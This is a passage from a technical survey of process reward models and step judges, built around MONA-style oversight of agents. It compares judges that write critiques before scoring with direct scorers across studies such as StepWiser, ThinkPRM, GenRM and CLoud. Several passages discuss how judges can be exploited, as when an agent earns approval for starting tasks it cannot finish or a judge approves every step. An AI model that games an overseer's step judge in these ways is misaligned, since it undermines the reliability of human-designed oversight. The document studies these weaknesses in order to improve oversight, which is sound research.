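Neither study includes a judge that writes a critique before scoring, so they can't show that written critiques are unnecessary. But they do raise the standard for a fair comparison. An overseer who has past runs of the same task should give them to the direct scorer too before deciding that critiques are worth writing.

### Progress in text environments

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with and without reasoning on agent tasks. Its benchmark has 2,454 trajectories from five text environments: household chores in AlfWorld, science experiments in ScienceWorld, online shopping in WebShop, block stacking in BlocksWorld and adventure games in TextWorld. Half are successful runs by an expert, and half are random actions on the same tasks.

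They measure error by EPIC distance, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It compares two reward functions while ignoring differences that would not change which policy is best. In the simplified form that Shen and colleagues use, it is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the labels. The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Rearranging gives ρ = 1 − 2D², so a distance of 0.349 corresponds to a correlation of 1 − 2 × 0.122, or about 0.76. As with any correlation, a judge that overrates every step by the same amount loses nothing.

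The table shows the distances for two prompted models and one trained direct scorer. The prompted models, Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, are both open-weight. Qwen3-14B can answer with or without reasoning first, and gpt-oss-20b has a setting for how much it reasons.

| Environment | Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | Qwen3-14B, reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, low effort | gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | Direct scorer trained on all five |
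|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 0.395 | 0.370 | 0.368 | 0.366 | 0.178 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.542 | 0.371 | 0.394 | 0.391 | 0.283 |
| WebShop | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.376 | 0.374 | 0.285 |
| BlocksWorld | 0.466 | 0.436 | 0.362 | 0.363 | 0.489 |
| TextWorld | 0.316 | 0.211 | 0.119 | 0.115 | 0.177 |
| Overall | 0.424 | 0.349 | 0.324 | 0.322 | 0.282 |

Reasoning helped Qwen3-14B in every environment and raised its overall correlation from about 0.64 to 0.76. Almost half of the improvement comes from ScienceWorld, where a judge has to follow several steps of cause and effect, and most of the rest comes from TextWorld. The gains in AlfWorld and BlocksWorld are small. More reasoning effort barely helped gpt-oss-20b, but that model already reasons at low effort, so the comparison is between some reasoning and more.

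The direct scorer did best overall, although it has only 1.5 billion parameters and writes nothing. It was trained on 175,000 pairs of trajectories from the same five environments, while the prompted models had no training on them. Direct scorers trained on a single environment did worse overall than the prompted models, with distances between 0.476 and 0.597, and their error rose by 138% on average in environments outside their training data. Even the scorer trained on all five environments did worse than the prompted models in BlocksWorld. As in Shan and colleagues' experiments, relevant training data matters more than whether the judge writes, and reasoning helps most where such data is missing.

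The comparison with Qwen3-14B also does not fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because the appendix's two prompts for switching it on and off differ in wording as well as in whether they allow it. One includes instructions to review the history and evaluate progress strictly. The other includes a line reading "Without Thinking" and an instruction to rely on intuition. Both require an answer that contains only a score, so any reasoning must take place in a separate passage before the answer. The result suggests that reasoning of some kind helps, but the visible answer contains no critique for a supervisor to read.

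Another problem is that the labels measure progress rather than step value. Step t of an expert run with T steps is labeled t/T, and every step of a random run is labeled 0. In one household task, the agent has to put a hot potato on the dining table. Picking up the potato is labeled 0.33, heating it 0.67 and putting it on the table 1. But an expert who has just picked up the potato is going to succeed, so the value of that step under the expert's policy is close to 1. For an agent that often forgets to heat it, the value of the same step might be 0.2, even though the progress is the same.

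The random runs may also make the test easier than it looks. Correlation is undefined for a run labelled 0 throughout, so the calculation presumably pools the two runs of each pair. Pooling would fit the distance of 0.540 that Shen and colleagues report for a rule that scores every step by its position in the run. If the runs are pooled, a judge could do well just by telling expert from random behaviour. A judge that gave 1 to every expert step and 0 to every random step, without estimating progress, would get a distance of about 0.30 for six-step runs and 0.34 for very long ones, which is about as good as the best prompted judges in the table.

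Shen and colleagues designed their own method, StateFactory, so that the score depends on written text. A language model lists the relevant objects and their properties, and does the same for the goal. A small embedding model then turns the two lists into vectors and scores how similar they are. The distance was 0.57 when the embedding model compared raw observations with the goal, 0.43 with a plain-text summary and 0.30 with the full list of properties. So writing out intermediate results can make a score much more accurate when the model that computes it is weak. A large language model that scores the step itself may benefit less.

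### Robots and computer use

*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on robots. Image-processing models saw a demonstration of a task and one picture from an attempt at it, then estimated what percentage of the task was complete. Each model answered both directly and with a structured prompt that made it first find the closest step in the demonstration and then reason about the difference.

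Averaged over demonstrations in pictures and in text, the reasoning prompt reduced the error for seven of 13 models and increased it for six. GPT-5's error fell slightly, from 21.3 to 19.6, while the error of one model with 38 billion parameters rose from 30.8 to 43.6. Reasoning affected ordering more consistently, making the scores rise more reliably as the task advanced for 11 of the 12 models with usable figures. It would therefore help a supervisor who needs only the order of the scores more than one who needs their size.

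Training helped, as it did for Shan and colleagues. A model with 3 billion parameters had an error of 39.0 when answering directly and 41.8 with the reasoning prompt. Training it to reason about progress cut the error to 17.5, lower than GPT-5's. But Zhang, Qian and colleagues trained the model only to reason before scoring, so again it isn't clear how much a model that scores directly would have improved with the same examples.

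*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, comes closer to the judgement that a step judge has to make. It compares language models' judgements of each step with human labels, at several levels of reasoning effort. On most questions, the models agreed more with the human labels when they reasoned more, although they sometimes did better with no reasoning than with a little. The exception was the question most like a forecast, which is whether the agent's current subgoal is feasible. On that question, two of the models, Terra and Sol, generally agreed less with the labels as they reasoned more, apparently because they came to overestimate what was feasible.

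These labels are human opinions, not rollout estimates, and judges can reasonably disagree. If an agent adds a feature but introduces a bug, for example, one judge might say the step made progress and another that it didn't. Overestimating feasibility would still be a serious fault in MONA, because the agent would earn approval for starting things it can't finish.

### Forecasts of world events

Forecasting elections, prices or court rulings is like judging an agent's steps, because the answer depends on events that haven't happened yet. But researchers can't rerun these events the way they can rerun an agent's policy, so they score each forecast against a single outcome. They usually use the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Someone who always answers 50% gets a score of 0.25.

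Asking a model to reason first has had little effect on its Brier score. In *CHAIN* (2026), a study of calibrated forecasting, the average score over four sets of questions improved from 0.265 with direct answers to 0.259 with reasoning. Reasoning helped on three sets and hurt on the fourth, and both averages are worse than always forecasting 50%. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many prompts against a control. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the score by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, in which the model starts from a prior probability and updates it on evidence, worsened the score by 0.03, which was significant.

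In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made a comparison close to the one missing from Shan and colleagues' paper. They gave questions and relevant news articles to a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast. In one condition, the model reasoned freely. In the other, they inserted an empty reasoning passage so that the same model had to answer at once.

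Free reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on questions like those in training, and by less on others. The model's stated confidence was almost the same in both conditions. In about two thirds of cases, the immediate answer was also the one the model most often reached after reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly makes the model commit more firmly to an answer it already favoured.

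This is good evidence that a trained forecaster may not need to write before each forecast, but it doesn't show that reasoning was useless in training. The model learned to forecast while reasoning, and some of what it learned may carry over to its immediate answers. A direct scorer that had never reasoned could do worse. On the other hand, this model isn't used to answering immediately, which should make reasoning look more useful than it is, but the measured gain was still small.

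Many of these questions also depend on facts that are not in the articles. Sarfati and colleagues sorted 302 questions into thirds by how widely the model's immediate answers were spread. With reasoning, accuracy rose from 54% to 56% in the third with the least spread, from 35% to 39% in the middle third, and from 9% to 13% in the third with the most spread, where the right answer rarely appeared in the prompt. With about 100 questions in each group, the differences between these gains are too small to interpret. But a simple classifier used the spread and related signals from the immediate answer to let the model skip reasoning when it seemed settled. This saved 30% to 47% of the tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

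## Step judges trained with and without written reasoning

Unlike Shan and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues trained two judges that differ in little except whether they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They did this for StepWiser, their judge of mathematics solutions, and mainly tested how well the judges found errors, not how well they forecast success. How much we can learn about step value from this and similar studies depends on what their labels measure.

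### Human marks and rollout labels

Labels for process reward models come from people, rollouts or other language models, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). People usually label each step as correct or incorrect. PRM800K, for example, contains about 712,000 such labels on solutions to mathematics problems. In ProcessBench, the benchmark that most of these studies use, human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, if any.

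A judge's ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions that contain an error and one on solutions that don't. For example, accuracies of 66.5% and 80.0% give a score of 72.6. A judge that approves every step scores 0 because it never finds an error.

These marks record step correctness, so a judge would lose credit for approving step B in the refund example because the agent usually recovers. A ProcessBench score is therefore only indirect evidence of how well a judge predicts step value.

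Rollout labels do concern a step's value, although developers usually reduce them to good or bad. *R-PRM* (2025) warns of their cost, bias and noise.

### How StepWiser learns to judge

Xiong and colleagues first changed what counts as a step. Developers often split a solution at every blank line, which can separate an equation from the sentence that introduces it. Xiong's team instead had a large model divide solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose, then trained the policy to mark such chunks as it writes. Their 7-billion-parameter policy produced 6.8 chunks per solution instead of 9.9 fragments, and its accuracy on a standard mathematics test stayed at 73.3%.

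They next ran 16 rollouts from the end of each chunk and tried three rules for turning the success rates into labels. Q is the success rate after the chunk, and Q₀ is the rate before it.

- Absolute value: the chunk is good if Q > 0.
- Relative effective reward: the chunk is good if Q + α(B − B₀) > 0. Here B = 1 − (1 − Q)⁴ is the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds after the chunk, B₀ is the same chance before it, and α is a weight.
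- Value ratio: the chunk is good if Q/Q₀ > γ, where γ is a threshold.

The table applies these rules to the refund example, assuming the agent had a 0.5 chance of success before either step. It uses the settings for the 7-billion-parameter model, α = 0.8 and γ = 0.7.

| Rule | Step A, from 0.5 to 0.2 | Step B, from 0.5 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 0.20, good | 0.80, good |
| Relative effective reward | −0.08, bad | 0.85, good |
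| Value ratio | 0.40, bad | 1.60, good |

The two relative rules distinguish the steps, which the absolute rule can't do, but they still don't give the judge a value to predict. Three steps in a row could lower the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.60, then to 0.45, then to 0.34, and the ratio rule would label all of them good. The labels are also noisy. If a step leaves the chance of success at exactly 0.5, two independent sets of 16 rollouts will still make it look bad about 17% of the time.

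Good steps outnumbered bad ones, making up 70.2% of the smaller model's steps under the absolute rule, so a judge could earn a high reward by approving nearly everything. Xiong and colleagues dropped examples from the larger class until the two classes were equal in size. When they skipped this step, the 7-billion-parameter judge's ProcessBench score fell from 60.5 to 47.9. It approved more of the correct solutions but missed many more errors.

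The last stage is reinforcement learning. The judge writes four critiques of a chunk, each ending in a verdict of positive or negative, and earns a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the label and 0 otherwise. Training then makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely. Labelling the data took about 14 days on eight A100 processors, and training the judge took another five days.

The judge's instructions don't quite match its labels. The judge must decide whether the chunk contains "any explicit errors", but its reward depends on how the rollouts turned out. A judge that correctly reported the misspelled column and gave a negative verdict would get no reward for step B.

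### Separating the writing from the training

StepWiser differs from ordinary direct scorers both in writing first and in learning by reinforcement. To separate the two, Xiong and colleagues trained a version under the same reinforcement procedure but told it to give its verdict at once, with a penalty for breaking the required format. It learned to leave out the reasoning in fewer than 20 training steps. They also trained a small judge to write critiques without online reinforcement, by having it imitate sampled critiques whose verdicts had matched the labels. These are the ProcessBench scores under the value-ratio rule:

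| Judge | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, trained to imitate the labels | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Critique first, trained to imitate successful critiques | 23.1 | – |
| Direct, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Critique first, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

For the small model, reinforcement learning raised the direct judge's score by 10.2 points, and writing critiques added only 1.9 more. Without reinforcement learning, the small judge that wrote critiques did slightly worse than the direct one. For the larger model, reinforcement learning added 12.2 points and writing critiques added another 12.6. The appendix lists the larger direct judge's score before reinforcement learning as 38.7 instead of 35.7. If that is correct, reinforcement learning added 9.2 points, and the gain from writing is unchanged.

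This is good evidence that writing can help a judge find errors when the base model is strong enough. The two judges trained with reinforcement learning share a base model, labels and reward, and the 12.6-point gap between them is large, although each score seems to come from a single training run. Xiong and colleagues attribute the larger gain at 7 billion parameters to that model's stronger reasoning, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Shan and colleagues found that judges that write a critique first forecast better even at 0.6 billion parameters.

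Writing out its reasoning first helped the larger judge almost entirely by making it better at finding errors. Averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench, the judge was right on 58.9% of flawed solutions when it wrote first and 39.8% when it didn't. On correct solutions, the figures were 62.8% and 61.8%. That makes sense if the judge has to redo a calculation to see that it is wrong, but the results don't show how much writing would help with a forecast that depends mainly on the agent's habits.

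Xiong and colleagues also tested the small judges on held-out rollout labels, which are closer to step value. The judge that wrote its reasoning first was again more accurate, but they show this only in a plot. A correct prediction on these labels means only that the judge identified whether the success rate had fallen below a threshold.

Taking the majority verdict of eight critiques raised the larger judge's scores by only 1.3 to 2.2 points, depending on the labelling rule. Xiong and colleagues suggest that voting helps less when there are only two possible verdicts. The gain could also be small because the judge tends to make the same mistakes across critiques.

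The advantage also shrank when the judges were used to guide a policy as it solved problems. In one test, the policy wrote a solution chunk by chunk, and whenever the judge rejected a chunk, the policy tried again, up to five times. The larger policy solved 57.4% of problems with no judge, 61.3% with the direct judge that imitated labels, and 63.3% with StepWiser, when both judges were trained on the value-ratio rule. StepWiser's lead over the direct judge was 2 points here, compared with almost 25 on ProcessBench, and it combines the effects of writing and reinforcement learning. With StepWiser, the policy also wrote more text that the judge rejected, 295 tokens per solution against 220 with the direct judge.

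### Fewer labels or better judgements

A judge that needed fewer human labels would be useful even if it were no more accurate. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained ThinkPRM, a critique-first judge, on very few labels. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, to check solutions from PRM800K step by step, and kept only the critiques whose verdicts all matched the human labels. They then fine-tuned other reasoning models on 1,000 of these critiques, which cover about 8,000 labelled steps. For comparison, they trained direct scorers from the same base models on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K, about 90 times as many.

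On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scored 87.3 and 85.7, beating direct scorers by up to 8 points. These scores aren't comparable with StepWiser's because they are for a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, on which random guessing gets 39.1 and 32.7.

Khalifa and colleagues also trained the direct scorer on 1,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 98,000 solutions, and it was less accurate than ThinkPRM even with the full set. ThinkPRM's advantage in this experiment was therefore higher accuracy as well as cheaper labels. However, the experiment measured accuracy at recognising errors that people had marked, and none of the training labels came from rollouts.

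Much of the fine-tuning seems to have taught the models to deliver a usable verdict. Before fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 72.8 and 67.8, and 13% to 19% of its outputs were unusable because it got stuck in loops, ran out of space or gave its answer in the wrong format. After fine-tuning, only 2.3% were unusable. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from about 5 to about 76, and its unusable outputs fell from more than half to about 2%. A model that can already check mathematics may need few examples to learn to finish and state its verdict clearly, whereas a direct scorer has to learn from the labels how to score a solution without writing out the check.

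The number of labels also understates how much training material ThinkPRM received. The 1,000 critiques average 1,037 tokens each, so they contain about a million tokens of written checking that the direct scorer wasn't trained on. But ThinkPRM probably wasn't just copying a better judge, because QwQ-32B-Preview scored only 50.6 and 55.5 when prompted in the same way, well below the 14-billion-parameter model's scores before fine-tuning.

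ThinkPRM and the direct scorer share a base model but use different amounts of computation. ThinkPRM typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to check a solution, and the direct scorer writes none. Khalifa and colleagues' equal-token comparison is between ThinkPRM and the prompted judge, which ThinkPRM beat by 7.2 points on part of ProcessBench. When they made ThinkPRM recheck its work on 200 problems, it beat the direct scorer by 15 points, but the rechecking also widened the difference in computation.

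A developer could instead use the same computation to generate more candidate solutions. Suppose a solution takes about 700 tokens to write, as in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, and the policy and judge are the same size. Writing and reading one solution then takes about 1,400 token-steps with a direct scorer and 2,400 to 6,400 with ThinkPRM, so the direct scorer could choose from roughly two to five times as many solutions for the same computation. It is unclear whether the extra candidates would close the gap, because they also give a weak judge more chances to pick a bad one. On physics questions, the direct scorer's results dropped substantially when it had 32 candidates.

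The tests that showed ThinkPRM ahead in practical use were small. On 86 physics questions, it beat the direct scorer by 8 percentage points, or about seven questions. On 200 programming problems, it led by 4.5 points, or nine problems. In a search over solutions to 100 mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter version led by about 5 points. Still, ThinkPRM led in all three tests, and the judges had trained only on mathematics, so the results suggest that written checking carries over to new subjects better than direct scoring.

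Khalifa and colleagues report that scores from judges like ThinkPRM can cluster near 0 and 1, because they come from the probability of "yes" after the critique has already reached a conclusion. This weakness is largely invisible in these tests, since it does little harm when a judge only has to decide whether a solution is right. It matters for forecasting, because a MONA overseer needs to know whether a step leaves the agent with a 20% or an 80% chance of success. Khalifa and colleagues also found that once ThinkPRM has called one step wrong, it is more likely to call later steps wrong, so its verdicts on separate steps aren't independent.

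### Judges that also run code

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a judge that reasons about a step, writes and runs code to check it, and then gives a verdict. To label the steps, they estimated the success rate before and after each one from 32 to 128 rollouts, and labelled the step good if the rate after it was at least 0.8 times the rate before. They then had QwQ-32B check each step for errors and discarded any solution where the two methods disagreed about a step, which removed about 51% of the data.

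The filter reduces noise, but it also removes the cases in which step correctness and step value differ. It would remove both steps of the refund example, because step A is correct but lowers the chance of success, and step B is wrong but raises it. A judge trained on the remaining steps could get the same verdicts right by learning either to detect errors or to forecast success. GenPRM's rollouts also came from a specialised mathematics model, while a general-purpose model wrote the solutions, so the success rates don't measure the steps' value under the policy that took them.

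As a control, Zhao and colleagues trained a direct judge on the same data to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately, using its original output layer. This avoids one weakness of Shan and colleagues' comparison, in which the direct scorer had to learn a new output layer. But the full GenPRM also receives the results of running code, which the direct judge lacks. Zhao and colleagues also define a version of GenPRM without code, which is a fairer comparison for the direct judge.

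The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM beat a 72-billion-parameter direct scorer on ProcessBench when it combined several critiques, but writing critiques can offset the computation saved by using a smaller model. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to model size, so for a 700-token solution the smaller judge can write about 6,500 tokens before it uses as much computation as one pass of the larger one. If the solution has seven steps, that allows about 930 tokens per step for a single critique, or about 115 tokens each for eight. The two judges also had different base models and training data, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of writing.

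Work on judges of visual reasoning has the same problem. *VRPRM* (2025) describes a judge that writes its reasoning before its verdict, trained on 5,500 labelled steps with reasoning and 40,000 examples without it. This again suggests critique-first judges can learn from little labelled reasoning. But the earlier image judges it lists neither reason in writing nor use reinforcement learning, so a lead over them could come from either change. Crediting the whole lead to written reasoning could be misleading, since reinforcement learning accounted for more than four fifths of the gain in StepWiser's small model.

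### Judges of computer-use and tool-using agents

In *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a written rationale helps a judge of agent steps. Their judge is given a phone's screen, the user's instruction and the agent's proposed action, and classifies whether the action helps complete the task. They trained it on 52,000 actions that people had labelled positive or negative. These labels are closer to step value than error labels are, because annotators considered whether each action contributed to the whole task. But they are opinions about single actions, and nobody ran the agent onward to measure its chance of success.

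GPT-4o wrote a rationale for each human label. Chen and colleagues then trained one judge on the labels alone and another to write a rationale before its verdict. Each judge chose among three actions proposed by the same agent on AndroidControl, a benchmark that compares the chosen action with one recorded in advance. The table gives the percentage of chosen actions that were the right type, such as a tap or text entry, and the percentage that fully matched the recorded action. It also includes a version in which the agent ranked the actions by its own internal scores.

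| Method of choosing the action | Right type | Full match |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, no choice among candidates | 77.4 | 62.3 |
| Agent ranks its own candidates | 80.8 | 64.8 |
| Judge, score only | 80.9 | 64.9 |
| Judge, rationale first | 81.1 | 65.2 |

Rationales added only 0.2 points on one measure and 0.3 on the other, though Chen and colleagues call the improvement notable. The direct judge provides about nine tenths of the total gain. Giving the rationale-writing judge five candidates instead of three added 0.6 points on each measure, at least twice as much as the rationales did.

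The test may not be sensitive enough to reveal a larger benefit. The agent's ranking of its own candidates is almost as good as either judge's, which leaves little room for a better judge to show an advantage. Matching a recorded action is also a short task that may need little reasoning. Another possible explanation is that a judge trained to imitate GPT-4o's rationales learns to justify a verdict without learning to reach one, because GPT-4o wrote them for labels that people had already chosen.

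Better labels improved the judge's accuracy more clearly. A judge trained on GPT-4o's labels, which were 86% accurate with a basic prompt, reached 86.3% accuracy. A judge trained on human labels, which were 98% accurate, reached 94.9%. On 116 longer tasks in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone environment, the agent succeeded 33.6% of the time when guided by the first judge and 36.2% when guided by the second, a difference of three tasks. Chen and colleagues report their comparison of judges with and without rationales only for single actions, so it doesn't show whether rationales help on longer tasks.

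*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's actions by subgoal and has a prompted model with 27 billion parameters assess each action and each group. The study did not test the system without these written judgements. The closest test removed a reference that the model writes beforehand, setting out the correct result and the constraints on it. Accuracy against human labels then fell from 81.3% to 77.9%, mainly because the judge approved more bad actions. A written standard thus seems to help, but the judge wrote a summary of the evidence for each action in both versions.

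That judge is also given the actions and screenshots that follow the step within its group, so it can check whether a click had the intended effect. A judge that forecasts step value has to predict this. The first judge's accuracy therefore can't show how well it would forecast, and that judge couldn't supply MONA's approval.

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a judge for agents that search the web and use other tools in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*. The judge writes its reasoning, then a critique, then a score for the whole trajectory. It always reasons first in the main experiments, so those experiments don't show whether reasoning makes its score more accurate.

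They did vary whether the agent could read the critique during training. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, an agent trained without the judge answered 34.0% correctly. Adding the judge's score to the reward raised this to 36.9%, and also letting the agent revise its attempts after reading the critiques raised it to 43.7%. The last agent could not read critiques during the test, so its gain came from what it had learned in training. But it also trained on a second attempt at each question, and Fan and colleagues did not test how much a second attempt without a critique would have helped.

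## Reward models trained to critique before they score

In 2024, researchers began training reward models that judge whole answers to write a critique before scoring. These judges read finished work and have nothing to forecast, so their accuracy is only indirect evidence about step value. But some studies of these judges change only who writes the critiques or how many the judge averages over, which studies of step judges rarely do.

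An ordinary reward model is a direct scorer that learns from pairs of answers, in each of which a person or a stronger model has marked the better one. If the model gives the preferred answer a score of r⁺ and the rejected one r⁻, the usual loss is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻).

The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which takes σ(r⁺ − r⁻) as the probability that the labeller prefers the first answer. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful, and a single score doesn't estimate the chance of success.

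### Critique-out-loud reward models

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLoud, a reward model with two output layers, or heads. The language model's original head, which predicts words, writes a critique of the answer. A new head then scores the answer based on the prompt, the answer and the critique. Training has three stages.

1. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, writes a critique of every answer in the training data, and CLoud learns to imitate these critiques.
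2. CLoud writes its own critiques of the same answers, and these replace the teacher's.
3. The scoring head learns from the new critiques while the model keeps practising writing them.

The last stage uses a joint loss:

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + λ × (critique loss).

The critique loss is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the words of the two critiques. It preserves the model's ability to write critiques as it learns to score. The weight λ was 1.25 for the smaller model and 0.75 for the larger one.

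Ankner and colleagues trained CLoud and a direct scorer from the same Llama 3 base models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and tuned the learning rate for each. They tested both on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers covering chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, where a judge is right if it scores the better answer higher. CLoud was on average 4.65 percentage points more accurate than the direct scorer at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points more accurate at 70 billion. As with StepWiser, the advantage was smaller in use than on the benchmark. When the judges had to pick the best of 16 answers to difficult user requests, CLoud's picks beat a larger model's answers more often than the direct scorer's picks did, by 1.84 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.89 points at 70 billion.

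### Training on the teacher's critiques

The training stage in which CLoud's own critiques replace the teacher's is essential. Ankner and colleagues trained another version without it, so the scoring head learned from the teacher's critiques but had to work with CLoud's own in the tests. The table compares the loss from skipping this stage with the gain from critiques.

| Test | Model size | CLoud's gain over the direct scorer | Cost of training on the teacher's critiques | What remains of the gain |
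|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 8 billion | 4.65 | 5.60 | −0.95 |
| RewardBench | 70 billion | 5.84 | 3.03 | 2.81 |
| Best of 16 | 8 billion | 1.84 | 3.31 | −1.47 |
| Best of 16 | 70 billion | 0.89 | 1.56 | −0.67 |

In three of the four comparisons, the judge that writes a critique does worse than the one that writes nothing. This is probably because the teacher's critiques are more reliable than CLoud's, so a scoring head trained on the teacher's critiques gives too much weight to those from a weaker writer. The scores therefore seem to depend at least partly on the critiques, though only changing the critiques' text can show how.

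A step judge trained to imitate a stronger model's critiques faces the same risk if its scoring part is never trained on critiques the judge wrote itself. Judges trained by reinforcement learning, such as those of Shan and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues, avoid this risk because training rewards them for the scores they give after writing their own critiques.

### Averaging and the length of the answer

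CLoud can also average its scores over several critiques of an answer. With up to 16 critiques, accuracy rose only in RewardBench's reasoning category, and by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger one. Averaging made no difference to the choice among 16 answers.

Ankner and colleagues then sorted the reasoning items by length, counting each sentence of an answer as one step. For the smaller model, averaging critiques helped consistently only when answers had one or two steps. For longer answers, its accuracy fell when it averaged more than eight critiques.

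Averaging more critiques can make a judge worse, because it strengthens whatever most of them conclude. If a single critique leads to the right ranking of a pair 60% of the time, the majority of nine independent critiques will be right 73% of the time. But if a single critique is right only 40% of the time, the majority of nine will be right only 27% of the time. This could easily happen when an error is buried in a long answer, since most critiques would miss it.

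An agent's trajectory can run to dozens of steps, so this is a reason not to rely on averaging to judge long tasks. The evidence isn't strong, because the number of sentences is a crude measure of the number of steps and the breakdown covers only one model. But it agrees with the theoretical argument that many short critiques can't replace one that covers the work to the end.

### What the direct scorer never saw

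The 405-billion-parameter teacher wrote the critiques, labelled the better answer in each training pair, and judged the best-of-16 picks against the larger model's answers. The direct scorer learned only from the teacher's preference labels, one per pair, while CLoud also learned from the teacher's detailed assessment of both answers.

Some of CLoud's advantage may therefore come from what it learned in training, not from writing a critique before each score. One sign of this is that the 8-billion-parameter CLoud model beat even the 70-billion-parameter direct scorer on chat and safety. Comparing two chat replies usually takes little step-by-step calculation, so what the model learned about good answers from the teacher's critiques seems a likelier cause than the extra computation from writing a critique. An experimenter could test this by training a direct scorer to write the teacher's critiques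 as well, but having it give its score first. Ankner and colleagues compared CLoud only with an ordinary direct scorer.

One of their examples also shows that a correct ranking can come with a misleading critique. The question asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The answer is −2, but the rejected solution gives −1. The smaller CLoud model's critique of that solution calls −1 "the only valid solution" and then recommends checking it, which would have shown that it is wrong. The model still scored the right solution higher, at 0.0027 against −0.0149. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap gives the right solution a 50.4% probability of being preferred, so the ranking was close to chance. A supervisor who trusted the critique would have accepted the wrong solution even though the scores favored the right one.

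### Two versions of one verifier

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) makes a closer comparison between two versions of a judge, GenRM, that share the same architecture. The direct version reads a problem and a solution, and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. The critique-first version checks the solution step by step in writing before it answers the same question. The team also trained an ordinary direct scorer, which takes its score from a special token instead of a word.

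In Shan and colleagues' experiment, the direct scorer might have done badly because it had to learn a new output layer. GenRM provides a relevant comparison, because its direct version answers with a word instead. That version did only about as well as the ordinary scorer, or slightly better, and the judge improved more when it also wrote a critique. However, the tasks differ, since GenRM judges finished solutions.

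Writing a critique helped most on two word puzzles, one of which was to join the last letters of the words in a list. The judges trained on lists of two to four words and were tested on lists of five or six. The critique-first version came close to a perfect judge, and choosing the solutions it scored highest raised the share of problems solved from 5% to 45.3%. These puzzles suit written checking unusually well, because the check is a short routine repeated for each word. Also, a program wrote the training critiques, so they contained no mistakes.

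In mathematics, the judges were trained on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The critique-first version did best on new problems of the same kind, where using it to select solutions raised the success rate from 73% to 93.4%. It also did better on MATH, a set of much harder competition problems, where it matched the ordinary direct scorer's result by choosing among 5 solutions instead of 32. But GenRM averages 32 critiques per solution, so judging 5 solutions takes 160 critiques, while the direct scorer judges 32 solutions in 32 single passes. Whether GenRM uses less compute overall depends on how much compute it takes to generate a solution compared with a critique.

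Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues give exact figures for the ordinary direct scorer on four sets of multiple-choice mathematics questions. This scorer is a reasonable stand-in for GenRM's direct version. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Questions | No judge | Direct scorer | Critique first, 32 critiques averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
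| High school | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The advantage grows with difficulty, but it is small compared with the gain from using either judge. The college and algebra sets have only 100 questions each, so the lead on each is three or four questions.

GenRM's advantage comes only partly from averaging. On the college questions, a judge that wrote one critique could beat the direct scorer. More critiques did help, and on GSM8K the average over two sampled critiques beat the single critique that the model produces when it always picks the most probable next word. A MATH example suggests why averaging helps. The direct scorer missed an algebra error and gave the solution 0.827, while GenRM's average score was 0.438. If each critique led to a score near 0 or 1, about 14 of the 32 critiques approved the wrong solution, so a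 judge using only one would have had about a 44% chance of approving it.

The quality of the training critiques mattered too. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a larger model than GenRM, wrote the ones for GSM8K. Keeping only critiques with the right verdict leaves in many bad ones, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues therefore showed Gemini a correct solution to compare against while it wrote. They also discarded all critiques of a solution unless more than half of them reached the right verdict. The judge trained on these critiques was significantly more accurate than one trained on critiques written without a correct solution. Training on several critiques of each solution also helped, perhaps because their mistakes differ.

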